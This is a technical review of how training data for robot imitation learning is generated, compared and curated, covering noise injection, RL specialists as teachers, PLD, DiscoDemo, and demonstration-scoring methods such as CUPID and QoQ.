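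### Teaching recovery by disturbing the teacher

A script can also teach poorly even when the student sees everything the script sees. If the script always moves the gripper to the button along the same path, the student never learns what to do a centimetre to one side of it. Small errors can then compound, as they did for the student that got stuck against obstacles in Super Mario Bros.

Noise injection provides the missing examples by adding noise to the teacher's actions while recording the actions it originally output. Suppose a walking body's controller outputs 0.30 for a joint, and noise changes this to 0.42. The body lurches, and at the next timestep the controller outputs 0.18 to compensate. The dataset now pairs the lurch with the correction. This requires a teacher that can respond to the disturbance. Meta-World's controllers can, because they read the positions at every step, but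 a planned path played back without feedback contains no correction to record.

Wagener, Kolobov and colleagues applied this method to a simulated humanoid with 56 joints in *MoCapAct* (2022). They started from recordings of human movement, which show poses but not the motor commands that would produce them. They cut 836 clips into 2,589 overlapping snippets of four to six seconds and used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist to reproduce each one. The training took about 50 years of machine time.

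The researchers then recorded each specialist 200 times with random noise added to its actions. Half the recordings began at the start of the snippet and half at a random point, which further widened the range of states covered. The specialists had trained with the same amount of noise, so they could handle it. The dataset contains the action with and without the noise for each of its 67 million timesteps, and the students learned from the actions without it.

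One student that learned all the snippets by plain imitation earned 80 per cent of the specialists' average reward. Giving more weight to the better recordings raised this to up to 84 per cent, and the best student outperformed the specialist on 13 per cent of snippets. On average, the specialists lasted for 99.7 per cent of a snippet before straying too far from the human movement, and the student trained by plain imitation lasted for 85.5 per cent. Results were similar with a tenth as many recordings.

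Wagener and colleagues don't report results for a student trained on recordings without noise, so their results don't show how much the noise helped. Controlled tests, such as Zhang and colleagues' experiments with HalfCheetah, provide better evidence that it helps.

Pei and colleagues tested whether the disturbances should resemble the student's own mistakes. They first trained preliminary students on the catching task and measured how the students' actions differed from the teacher's. The resulting error model includes delays, systematic bias and mistakes that last several timesteps, with different values for each phase of the catch.

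They then searched for better arm movements in the last eight timesteps before contact, both to soften catches and to turn the teacher's failures into successes. They ran each candidate movement once undisturbed and 16 times with simulated student errors. They accepted a candidate as a repair for a failed catch only if it succeeded in the undisturbed run and in at least 12 of the 16 others. The final training data included the successful runs with simulated errors.

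| Demonstrations used for training | Student's success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Teacher's successful episodes, unchanged | 83.8 |
| New movements, tested without errors | 81.7 |
| New movements, tested with simple random errors | 82.2 |
| New movements, tested with errors that vary by phase | 86.8 |
| New movements, tested with errors that vary by phase and persist | 90.3 |

All five datasets were the same size, but the movements tested without errors produced the worst student, even though they covered 94.9 per cent of the throws, compared with 91.8 per cent for the final method, and had softer impacts on the hand than the teacher's own catches. Adding simple random errors to the tests made hardly any difference. When the errors were realistic, the student beat its privileged teacher by about five percentage points.

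The method both chooses robust movements and adds disturbed recordings, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The method also stores the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones, which ruined the student at the largest noise level in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Pei and colleagues keep a disturbed run only if it ended in a soft, secure catch, which may have removed the most harmful errors. They don't compare their results with those from storing the intended actions, which might work better still.

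### OneDemo's consistent demonstrations

Qian and colleagues' OneDemo generates its data from a single successful demonstration of each task. A language model divides the task into stages and names the object that matters in each. A small network then learns by trial and error how long each stage should last and how to shift or turn the hand's path. Its reward depends only on whether the whole task succeeds. The network still gets a lot of practice, since the training settings for the tasks described next amount to about 205,000 simulated episodes per task.

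Qian and colleagues tested OneDemo on DexMimicGen's nine two-armed tasks, which include threading, pouring and sorting cans. The generator succeeded in 98.4 per cent of new object layouts on average, and in at least 93.5 per cent on every task. They kept 1,000 successful episodes per task, the same number as in DexMimicGen's published data, and trained a student with a memory by behaviour cloning from images.

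Students trained on OneDemo's data succeeded in 99.6 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 76.3 per cent for students of the same type trained on DexMimicGen's data. The gain was largest on Transport, from 57.3 to 100 per cent, and smallest on Can Sorting, from 96 to 100. A diffusion policy trained on DexMimicGen's data averaged 82.7 per cent, so a more sophisticated student made up only part of the difference.

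Qian and colleagues compared coverage by measuring the spread of the objects' starting positions and angles. On every task, OneDemo's spread was 0.990 to 1.016 times DexMimicGen's. The researchers then measured each hand's path relative to the object, which removes differences due to layout, and calculated how far individual episodes strayed from the average path. OneDemo's data varied less on all nine tasks. They suggest that this consistency, with the same coverage, made the data easier to learn from.

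The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate consistency. The DexMimicGen scores come from that project's own paper, while Qian and colleagues trained the OneDemo students themselves, using target hand poses as actions, which seems to differ from the original set-up. The two generators also adapt movements differently, and DexMimicGen draws on several demonstrations. A cleaner test would train identical students on data from one generator and vary only the number of source demonstrations. Both sets of scores also use the best of several evaluations during training, which tends to inflate success rates.

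Qian and colleagues ran a smaller test on four tasks from RoboTwin, another two-armed benchmark. This test avoids one of these problems because they trained the comparison students themselves. With 50 demonstrations per task, OneDemo's data raised the students' average success rate from 28.5 to 48.3 per cent. The generator succeeded in 97.5 per cent of layouts on these tasks, about twice as often as the students that learned from it.

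The near-perfect results on the DexMimicGen tasks show that a student can learn very well without deliberate examples of recovery. Qian and colleagues measured coverage of object layouts, which does not show how a student should react once it has gone off course. Using target poses as actions may have helped here, because a low-level controller can then absorb small errors.

OneDemo is less suited to tasks that need constant correction, because it doesn't react to new observations within a stage. When it performed 15 Meta-World tasks itself, its success rate averaged 92.7 per cent but was only 75.2 per cent on Soccer and 56.8 per cent on Stick Pull. If a generator like this produced the training data for such tasks, a success filter would keep the attempts in which a fixed path happened to work, and the student would not learn from them how to correct itself within a stage.

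### Does simulated data work on a real robot?

Neither OneDemo nor the catching study used a physical robot, so their success rates apply only to simulation. Both also use the simulator to select which demonstrations to keep. If simulated grips are slightly too secure, the dataset can fill up with grasps that would slip in reality, and recording more demonstrations this way wouldn't help.

Pei and colleagues prepared their students for some of these differences by randomly varying delays, motor strength, the measured position of the object and the physics of contact. They say the students' robustness to real cameras and real contact is still unverified. Wagener and colleagues' data is further from practical use because it covers one simulated body on flat ground.

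Scripts also lose much of their advantage outside a simulator, because nothing supplies the exact position of every object. This may be one reason AutoRT's scripts succeeded in only 21 per cent of episodes on real robots. RDGen records simulation-trained specialists on a real robot, which gives the student real images and contact, but someone has to run the robot for every demonstration.

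## Do trained specialists teach robots better than people do?

On short tasks that need precision, such as plugging in a connector, students trained on data from reinforcement learning specialists have outperformed students trained on human demonstrations, even with the same number of successful episodes. But reinforcement learning can't solve every task, and in one test on long tasks human demonstrations were the better training data. Specialists can also act too fast for a student to copy, or repeat one solution so exactly that the student never learns to recover from a mistake.

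### How human demonstrations vary

People who operate a robot remotely differ in skill, path and speed, and the same person varies between attempts. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* that a student should learn only some of this variety. In their example, a robot pushing a T-shaped block onto a target can approach the block from the left or the right, and both are real strategies worth keeping.

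Differences in speed are less useful. If two people follow the same path but one moves twice as fast, a model that predicts ten actions at a time is trained on two conflicting answers for the same image. Shi and colleagues removed differences in speed from their data but kept differences in path. Their robot model improved by 15 per cent, about as much as it would have gained from 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

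Pauses cause a similar problem. Suppose a person holds the gripper still above a socket for ten timesteps to check the alignment, then pushes down. Ten of the 11 examples from that position show no movement, so a student that sees only the current image learns to push with a probability of 1/11 at each step. On average it pushes at the 11th step, as the person did, but in about 6 per cent of attempts it is still waiting after 30. A student that always takes the most probable action never pushes. Memory helps because it lets the student keep track of how long it has waited.

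### Operators of different skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how an operator's skill affects a model trained on their demonstrations. Six people used smartphones to control simulated robot arms over the internet. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. For most tasks, each recorded 50 demonstrations. One experienced operator also recorded a separate set of 200.

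These are the results for placing a square nut on a rod. The student with a memory is a recurrent network, which carries information from one timestep to the next.

| Demonstrators | Number of demonstrations | Average length (steps) | Success without memory (%) | Success with memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 100 | 357 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Adequate pair | 100 | 265 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
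| Experienced pair | 100 | 185 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs | 200 | 271 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| One experienced person | 200 | 151 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

The less skilled operators took longer, and the models trained on their data succeeded less often. On the easier task of moving a can between bins, operator skill made much less difference for the model with a memory, which succeeded in 92.0 per cent of attempts when trained on the inexperienced pair's data and 99.3 per cent when trained on the experienced pair's.

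Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's doubled the amount of data, which helped the model with memory but hurt the one without. Guo and colleagues found that mixing experienced and inexperienced demonstrators hurt performance on a similar task, but they kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, so every weak demonstration replaced a good one. A weak demonstration can therefore be better than none but worse than another good one. The single experienced operator's data gave the best results, though this may be partly because it contained only one person's style.

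The students also had to be able to represent different styles. When Mandlekar and colleagues made the student with a memory predict a single action instead of a mixture of possible actions, its success rate after training on data from several people fell. On a task with two arms, it fell by 58 per cent of its original value.

In the same study, human data gave much better results than data from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained an agent on the two easiest tasks, lifting a cube and moving the can, and recorded 300 episodes at each of several points in its training. Students with a memory succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with this data, compared with 100 per cent when they learned from the experienced operator. But at most of the recorded points the agent had a success rate of zero, so this was not a test of finished specialists. Even with a lot of tuning, the agent could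 not learn the harder tasks, including the nut and rod, which people could demonstrate.

### RLDG's test with equal numbers of episodes

By 2024, reinforcement learning on real robots had become good enough for a fairer test. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained specialists to insert connectors, fit a peg into a board with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and put an object in a bowl. For each task, they trained a classifier to recognise success and used its output as the reward. They gave each specialist 20 human demonstrations to start from and let a person intervene during training. After one to three hours of training, each specialist succeeded every time.

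The researchers then recorded the finished specialists, discarded any failures and used the recordings to fine-tune two existing generalists. One was OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters and divides each component of an action into 256 bins. The other was Octo, which produces continuous actions by diffusion. For comparison, they used the same settings to fine-tune both models on the same number of successful episodes from expert human operators.

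Specialist data raised OpenVLA's success rate by 33 percentage points on the peg and 23 on the connectors. Octo gained 10 and 37 points, though its success rates were lower overall. The differences were small for placing an object in a bowl, which requires less precision. OpenVLA went from 16 successes in 20 attempts to 19, and Octo from one to four.

OpenVLA needed far more episodes from people than from specialists to learn the same skill. It reached a 100 per cent success rate on a VGA connector after 45 specialist episodes, compared with 300 human ones. Xu and colleagues also tested it on a Type-C connector, which was not in the training data. It succeeded every time after training on 150 specialist episodes with VGA, USB and Ethernet connectors, but levelled off at 90 per cent with human demonstrations, even with 900 of them.

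Models trained on the specialists' data handled unfamiliar conditions better than the specialists did. In 80 attempts with four unfamiliar connectors, OpenVLA succeeded 73 times and the best single specialist 49 times. In the bowl task, with an unfamiliar object and tabletop, OpenVLA succeeded in ten of 20 attempts and the specialist in one. OpenVLA learned the precise movements from the specialists, but its earlier training on many other robot recordings probably helped it apply them to unfamiliar objects and settings.

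These comparisons measure the number of episodes, not the hours of human work. For each new specialist, people still had to supply starting demonstrations, interventions and examples for the classifier. For a single easy task, recording a few hundred demonstrations might be quicker than training a specialist.

A dataset can also combine human and specialist demonstrations. For a longer assembly task, in which the robot had to pick up the peg before inserting it, Xu and colleagues used human demonstrations for the grasp and specialist episodes for the insertion. OpenVLA trained on this mix succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 12 when people demonstrated everything. In *TANDEM* (2026), a planner similarly performs the parts of a task it can handle and a person demonstrates the rest, which produced 2.9 times as many demonstrations for the same amount of human time.

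### Were the actions better, or the coverage?

Specialist data might be better because the specialist chooses better actions, or because its episodes cover more useful situations. To separate these explanations, Xu and colleagues made a third dataset for the peg task. They kept the observations from the human demonstrations but replaced each human action with the one the specialist would have taken.

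| Dataset | Situations reached by | Actions chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Person | Person |
| Relabelled | Person | Specialist |
| Specialist | Specialist | Specialist |

With 25 to 75 episodes, relabelling the human data with the specialist's actions improved the success rate by more than 50 per cent and closed most of the gap with the specialist's own data. Relabelling changed the actions but kept the human data's coverage, so both contributed to the gap, but the actions mattered more.

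The recorded actions suggest why. When the gripper was in nearly the same place, the human commands clustered around zero, with only a slight tendency in the right direction, while most of the specialist's commands were large and pointed towards the hole. A student that copies the human data therefore learns to give mostly near-zero commands. Students trained on human demonstrations often pressed the peg or connector against the surface and stayed there, without making the small searching movements needed to find the opening.

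But besides changing the quality of the actions, relabelling replaces a person's varying habits with one consistent policy and makes the actions easier to predict from what the student observes. The student had only a camera on the robot's wrist, while a human operator might have been reacting to something outside its view. The specialist used the same camera, along with measurements of position, speed and force. Its actions were easier to learn from, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of skill from that of consistency, and it covers only one task.

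### Teachers that act too fast

Specialists finish tasks sooner than people because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ten steps per second, waiting one second before releasing an object reduces the value of success by 9.6 per cent. Even if waiting made success certain, immediate release would have a higher expected value if it succeeded more than 90.4 per cent of the time.

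The reward reflects only the specialist's own risk of failure. A specialist with excellent timing can release an object the moment it clears the edge of a bowl, but a student that imitates this and releases slightly too early misses. In Xu and colleagues' bowl task, students trained on specialist data sometimes released too early, and the object bounced out. A teacher that waited until the object was well inside the bowl would be slower but easier to copy safely.

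The students gained only part of the specialists' speed. OpenVLA finished tasks 0.3 to 2.3 seconds faster when trained on specialist data than on human data, but it was still much slower than the specialists. It chose four actions per second, compared with the specialists' ten, and this difference also changed how the arm moved.

A more basic limit is that someone has to define success in a form the training can use. This is simple for inserting a connector, which is either in the socket or not, but harder for folding a shirt well. And if reinforcement learning never finds a solution, there is no specialist whose behaviour can be recorded.

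### Specialists that start from the student's mistakes

A specialist trained on its own rarely enters the situations in which a generalist gets stuck, so its recordings don't show how to get out of them. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, address this with a method called PLD (probe, learn, distill). They freeze the generalist and train a small network for each task to correct its actions:

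$$a = a_{\text{generalist}} + a_{\text{correction}}, \qquad |a_{\text{correction}}| \le \xi$$

The limit ξ keeps the corrections small, so training starts close to what the generalist can already do. The generalist and the correction network together act as the specialist.

To record an episode, the researchers let the generalist act alone for a random number of steps, and then the specialist takes over and finishes the task. If the generalist has pushed a cube into a corner, the recording shows how to get it out. The generalist then trains on these episodes by ordinary imitation.

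On ten simulated tasks, results improved as the maximum length of the generalist's turn rose to 60 per cent of the episode, then got worse at 80 per cent. Xiao and colleagues describe the recordings as including the generalist's actions before the handover. A long turn may therefore fill the dataset with the behaviour that needed correcting, though they don't test this explanation.

PLD data improved three generalist models that had already learned from demonstrations for two simulated benchmarks. On LIBERO, the average success rate rose from 93.4 to 97.2 per cent for π0 and from 91.8 to 99.2 per cent for OpenVLA. On four SimplerEnv tasks, Octo's average rose from 71.8 to 96.6 per cent, a gain of about 25 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the SimplerEnv gain as more than 50 per cent, but only one task, picking up a carrot, improved that much.

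These models received PLD data on top of earlier training, so their gains don't show whether PLD data is better than human data. Xiao and colleagues compared the two more directly on 90 LIBERO tasks, using equal amounts of each. A π0 model trained on PLD data for all 90 tasks succeeded in 87.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 81.5 per cent when trained on human data and 48.8 per cent when trained on the generalist's own successful episodes.

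When the training data covered only some of the tasks, PLD's advantage over human data was mostly on those tasks. With a tenth of the tasks covered, the model scored 94.1 per cent on them with PLD data and 79.6 per cent with human data, but on the rest it scored 24.4 and 21.4 per cent. With 60 per cent of the tasks covered, PLD and human data were level on the rest. Human data did better in a test of longer tasks, where the model first learned the 90 tasks and then received one human demonstration of each longer task.

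The clearest evidence for PLD comes from a real robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 200 episodes from people, from specialists trained without the generalist's help, or from PLD. All three models succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts at inserting a peg. In picking up a cube, they succeeded as follows:

| Source of the 200 episodes | Successes in 30 attempts |
|---|---|
| People | 10 |
| Specialist trained without the generalist | 16 |
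| PLD | 30 |

The difference between people and the ordinary specialist could be due to chance, but PLD's lead over both is too large for that. The models trained on the other two datasets often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. Neither the people nor the ordinary specialist had entered that corner while recording, so relabelling their episodes with better actions would not have helped. Coverage therefore mattered more here than it did in RLDG's peg task.

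When the researchers added clutter that was not in the training data, the model succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts after training on PLD data, compared with 12 after training on human data. When they also changed the cube's colour, the figures were 20 and 10.

A generalist may also learn more easily from data that stays close to what it already does. Torne, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning with Super-Linear Scaling*, trained specialists in simulated kitchens made from phone scans of real ones. In one version, training in every kitchen started from human demonstrations. In another, the generalist's own successful attempts gradually replaced those demonstrations, and people helped only where the resulting specialist did poorly. The second version produced a better generalist with fewer human demonstrations. The researchers suggest that the variety in human behaviour made learning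 harder, but they didn't test this separately. The method saved human effort, but the computation took longer than collecting real-world demonstrations would have.

### Eight sources of data for the same student

*DISCODEMO* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. The researchers fine-tuned the same vision-language-action model, π0.5, on data from eight sources and tested it on four tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, stacking cubes and inserting two kinds of peg. The human dataset had 20 demonstrations per task, and each of the others had 3,000 successful simulated episodes.

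Their own method, DiscoDemo, trains a specialist to find several solutions. The specialist first practises from states near the end of a human demonstration, then from earlier and earlier ones. Each episode also has a random vector z, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The reward, leaving aside a penalty for rough contact, is

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, y\,\big\langle \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t),\, z\big\rangle$$

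φ is a learned network that summarises the state of the simulation in three numbers, and the expression in angle brackets measures how far that summary moves in the direction of z. The specialist therefore gets more reward when different values of z lead to different behaviour. The factor y is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, so this term gives no reward for new ways of failing. α sets the weight of the term.

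The table gives averages over the four tasks. PGDG adds perturbations to MimicGen's demonstrations, and ExpertGen uses reinforcement learning to steer a model first trained on the human demonstrations.

| Source of data | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the real robot (%) | Time per success in simulation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human demonstrations | 2 | 0 | 22.2 |
| Motion planner | 3 | 16 | 21.3 |
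| MimicGen | 39 | 24 | 15.5 |
| PGDG | 29 | 25 | 16.7 |
| PLD, reimplemented | 23 | 14 | 14.4 |
| ExpertGen, reimplemented | 28 | 18 | 12.1 |
| Specialist without the diversity reward | 40 | 39 | 5.3 |
| DiscoDemo | 62 | 78 | 6.6 |

A student that never succeeded is recorded as taking the full time limit, which raises the times for the human demonstrations and the planner.

The specialist trained without the diversity reward produced the fastest student, but that student failed in most attempts. Once such a specialist finds a quick solution, its training does little to encourage others, so thousands of recordings can follow nearly the same path. A student that drifts off that path has few examples to guide it back. Adding the diversity reward raised the student's success rate by 22 percentage points in simulation and 39 on the real robot, with the same number of episodes. Success also rose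 substantially when Park and colleagues added corrections from DAgger or from noisy demonstrations to the narrower data, which supports this explanation.

A student that completes a task faster can still complete it fewer times an hour if it fails more often. In simulated cube stacking, the student without the diversity reward took 5.1 seconds per success, compared with 18.5 for the MimicGen student, but it succeeded only 28.7 per cent of the time, compared with 48.7 per cent. If every failure uses up the 30-second limit, it stacks about 45 pairs of cubes an hour and the MimicGen student about 72.

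The low scores for PLD and ExpertGen need a different explanation. Both depend on an existing generalist, which in this test had learned from only 20 demonstrations per task. Park and colleagues also had to change the methods. PLD's correction network normally learns from images, but that failed within their computing budget, so they gave it the exact state of the simulator. PLD's specialists trained for about 2.5 million steps, compared with 50 million for DiscoDemo's. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well PLD works with a stronger generalist, as in the original experiments.

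Increasing α made the specialist's solutions more varied, but the student's average success peaked at a moderate value and then fell as the specialist became less reliable. This may help reconcile DiscoDemo with OneDemo, whose students did well with very consistent demonstrations. Those students output target hand poses, so they may have needed fewer examples of other routes. DiscoDemo gives clearer evidence about the effect of variety because it changed only the diversity reward.

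The specialists also learned to handle objects roughly, since a reward for quick success doesn't discourage it. In one peg task, specialists without safety measures moved the board an average of ten centimetres during successful insertions. Park and colleagues added a penalty for rough contact during training and discarded episodes with too much force. On that task, the penalty raised the share of successful episodes that passed the force filter from 24 to 46 per cent. Filtering only for success would have kept all the successful episodes, and the student would have learned to shove the board too.

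### Does DiscoDemo contradict RLDG?

RLDG found that specialists taught better than people when both supplied the same number of episodes. Ordinary specialists did poorly in DiscoDemo's tests, but that study used 20 human demonstrations and 3,000 episodes from every other source, so it can't show which kind of teacher is better per episode. DiscoDemo's main result is that one specialist can teach better than another if it covers more ways to succeed.

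DiscoDemo comes closest to comparing equal numbers of human and specialist demonstrations in its test against MimicGen, which adapts 20 human demonstrations into 3,000 episodes that preserve much of the original movement. In simulation, models trained on the ordinary specialist's episodes and on MimicGen's succeeded about equally often, at 40 and 39 per cent, though the specialist-trained models were about three times as fast. On the real robot, the specialist-trained models succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those trained on MimicGen's episodes. But MimicGen's episodes contain less variety than 3,000 new human demonstrations would, and the adaptation can introduce errors.

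It is harder to explain why RLDG's students did so well without a diversity reward. They learned from recordings made on the real robot, while DiscoDemo's students had to transfer from simulation. They also commanded small hand movements, which a fast low-level controller carried out, whereas DiscoDemo's students set joint positions and executed 15 actions before choosing new ones. Any of these differences could make narrow data less harmful. A direct test would train one student on equal numbers of human and specialist episodes of the same tasks, and vary how many different solutions the specialist demonstrates.

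## Can harmful demonstrations be found and removed?

Researchers can find many harmful demonstrations, but no single score finds every kind. A success check catches failed attempts, and measures of motion catch some clumsy ones. Demonstrations that succeed but teach a poor strategy are harder to detect, and the methods that detect them need test runs of the trained model or a few examples of good behaviour. Removing data is also risky, because a discarded episode may be one of the few that cover a difficult situation.

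### What a success filter leaves behind

Suppose a teacher attempts a task from 1,000 easy starting positions and 1,000 hard ones. It succeeds in 90 per cent of the easy attempts and 20 per cent of the hard ones, so a success filter keeps 900 easy episodes and 200 hard ones. Hard starts were half of the attempts but are only 18 per cent of the filtered data. In general, if a share h of the attempts begin from hard positions, their share after filtering is

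$$h' = \frac{h\,p_{\text{hard}}}{h\,p_{\text{hard}} + (1-h)\,p_{\text{easy}}}$$

where p_hard and p_easy are the teacher's success rates.

The student therefore gets the least practice where the teacher struggled most. To get equal numbers of easy and hard episodes, the teacher would have to make 4.5 hard attempts for every easy one (0.9/0.2). Training could instead draw each hard episode 4.5 times as often, but the student would still learn from only 200 different ones. Those 200 may also be biased, since the teacher probably succeeded mostly on the easiest of the hard starts.

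Gato's 80 per cent filter can also remove a disproportionate share of recordings from hard starting positions, because every episode of a task has to pass the same threshold. Filtering may still be worthwhile, since four out of five unfiltered recordings from hard starts show a failure. Researchers can at least measure the bias if they log the starting position of every attempt, including the discarded ones.

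### Three families of scores

A success filter keeps every demonstration that reaches the goal, however badly. Researchers have developed three families of scores that rank demonstrations more finely.

Motion measures, such as path length, smoothness of speed, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), use only the recorded movement. They are quick to compute, but path length also depends on how far away the object was. A filter on path length can therefore remove demonstrations with distant objects, much as a success filter removes those with hard starts.

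Statistical measures compare a demonstration with the rest of the dataset. DemInf, a method from 2025, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the mutual information between states and actions,

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S)$$

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A|S) measures how unpredictable they are once the state is known. A demonstration scores well if it adds variety without showing different actions from the other demonstrations in the same states. But a rare strategy can look inconsistent even when it is better than the common one.

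Influence methods estimate how the trained policy would change if a demonstration were given more or less weight in training. They come closest to measuring harm, but most require a trained policy and a lot of computation.

### How CUPID links demonstrations to success

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) estimate how each demonstration affects the student's expected return. They first train a student on all the demonstrations by behaviour cloning. They then run it, typically 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, and give each run τ a return R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure.

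The next step is to estimate what would happen if one demonstration ξ counted slightly more. If its loss ℓ(ξ) received a small extra weight ε, retraining would shift the student's weights θ at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how firmly the rest of the data holds each weight in place. A standard result from reinforcement learning gives the effect of the weights on the expected return J:

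$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Big]$$

The robot's physics doesn't appear here, because the student's weights affect only its choice of actions. Multiplying the two expressions gives CUPID's score,

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\Big], \qquad \Psi_a = -\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(s,a)$$

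where T is the number of steps in an episode. Ψ_a estimates how much extra weight on a recorded step (s, a) would raise the log-probability of an action a' that the student took in a test run.

A demonstration gets a high score if training on it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. Suppose extra weight on a demonstration raises the summed log-probabilities of the actions by 3 in one successful run and by 5 in one failed run. Leaving out the factor 1/T, its score is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so it does more harm than good. With n demonstrations, removing one with score Ψ should change the expected return by about −Ψ/n. The researchers remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add those with the highest scores from a new batch, and retrain.

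CUPID worked well on three real-robot tasks. In one, the robot had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the background was usually white when the pull was horizontal. When tested with a white background, a student trained on all the data often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and it succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 attempts. After CUPID removed the demonstrations behind this habit, the success rate was 84 per cent. On a knot-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, CUPID improved the success rate by 38 per cent, averaged over removing old demonstrations and selecting new ones.

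The remaining task was to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest lifted it into position. Agia and colleagues then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable without changing how the bin looked. The original student always slid the bin and always failed. CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations that encouraged sliding, and the new students succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of attempts. A success filter would have removed nothing, because every demonstration had succeeded when it was recorded. DemInf rated the lifting demonstrations lower because they varied more, so its student kept sliding the bin.

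CUPID could trace the failures caused by sliding only because the researchers tested the student with the altered bin. Sliding would not have caused any failures with the original bin.

In simulation, Agia and colleagues used RoboMimic, the recordings by six operators from Mandlekar and colleagues' study. The benefit of removing demonstrations varied greatly between tasks. About 15 per cent of the data was enough for lifting a cube, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the square nut. On a two-armed transport task, a model trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected by a mixture of CUPID's score and a measure of consistency, outperformed a published model ten times as large. But the same mixture failed on the recycling bin, for the same reason DemInf did.

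CUPID doesn't determine how many demonstrations to remove. It also scores each one separately. If two demonstrations are near duplicates, either may be dispensable, but removing both could leave a gap in the data. The scores are reliable only with enough test runs. Rankings stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on the simpler simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the transport task.

### Good examples instead of test runs

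Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace most of the test runs with a small set of good demonstrations, usually ten. Their method, QoQ, trains a policy on all the data and computes a gradient for each recorded step, which is the change in weights that would make the recorded action more likely. If a training step and a step from a good demonstration have similar gradients, learning one should help with the other. The score is

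$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in V}\; g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

where g is the gradient scaled to length 1 and V is the set of good demonstrations. Taking the maximum means that QoQ compares a reaching movement with the most relevant good step and ignores all the grasps.

QoQ then averages the scores over each episode and keeps the best episodes whole. When Lee and colleagues selected individual steps instead, they got many similar grasping steps and lost much of the reaching. Models trained on that data succeeded less often, which is direct evidence that a filter can hurt performance by reducing state coverage.

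The main comparisons were with Behavior Retrieval, which looks for steps similar to the good ones, and Flow Retrieval, which looks for similar motion in the images. The simulated dataset had 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin. The real-world dataset had 60 successful and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana.

| | Can, simulated (%) | Banana, real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of kept steps from successful episodes, QoQ | 99.4 | 83.6 |
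| The same, Behavior Retrieval | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| The same, Flow Retrieval | 56.9 | 57.7 |
| The same, no selection | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| Student's success rate, QoQ | 99.2 | 86.7 |
| Student's success rate, best alternative | 76.0 | 56.7 |

These tests are easier than they look. Lee and colleagues kept exactly as many episodes as had succeeded, and anyone who knows which episodes succeeded can filter on that directly. In the can task, they also removed the reaching movement from QoQ's good examples, because it appeared in both successful and failed episodes.

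In a harder test, the robot had to pick up and place a banana, but the 80 available demonstrations showed a peach, a mango, a snack and a packet of gum, and contained no failures. A student trained on the half that QoQ selected succeeded in 93.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for one trained on the half that Behavior Retrieval selected. In another experiment, QoQ scored the data using 20 test runs of the student instead of good demonstrations. It subtracted the score based on failed runs from the score based on successful ones, and the selected data again produced a better student than the full dataset.

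### Testing scorers on planted defects

A scoring method can be good at finding unusual demonstrations without finding the ones that harm the model trained on them. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested this by planting known defects in 40 per cent of a scripted controller's clean demonstrations of a simulated pick-and-place task. In one dataset the defects were subtle, such as shaking, a detour or an early end. In a separate dataset they were structural, with the gripper opening on the way to the goal and dropping the object.

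The table shows how well seven scorers separated clean from defective demonstrations. A detection score of 1 means every clean demonstration ranked above every defective one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every defective demonstration ranked above every clean one. The last column gives the student's success rate after training on the dropped-object data filtered by each scorer.

| Scorer | Uses the recorded states? | Detection, subtle defects | Detection, dropped object | Student's success, dropped object (%) |
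|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0 |
| Trajectory alignment | Yes | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3 |
| Isolation forest (finds outliers) | No | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3 |
| Length | No | 0.63 | 0.50 | 38.7 |
| Smoothness | No | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3 |
| Spread of actions | No | 0.00 | 0.47 | 30.7 |
| Combination of action measures | No | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32.0 |

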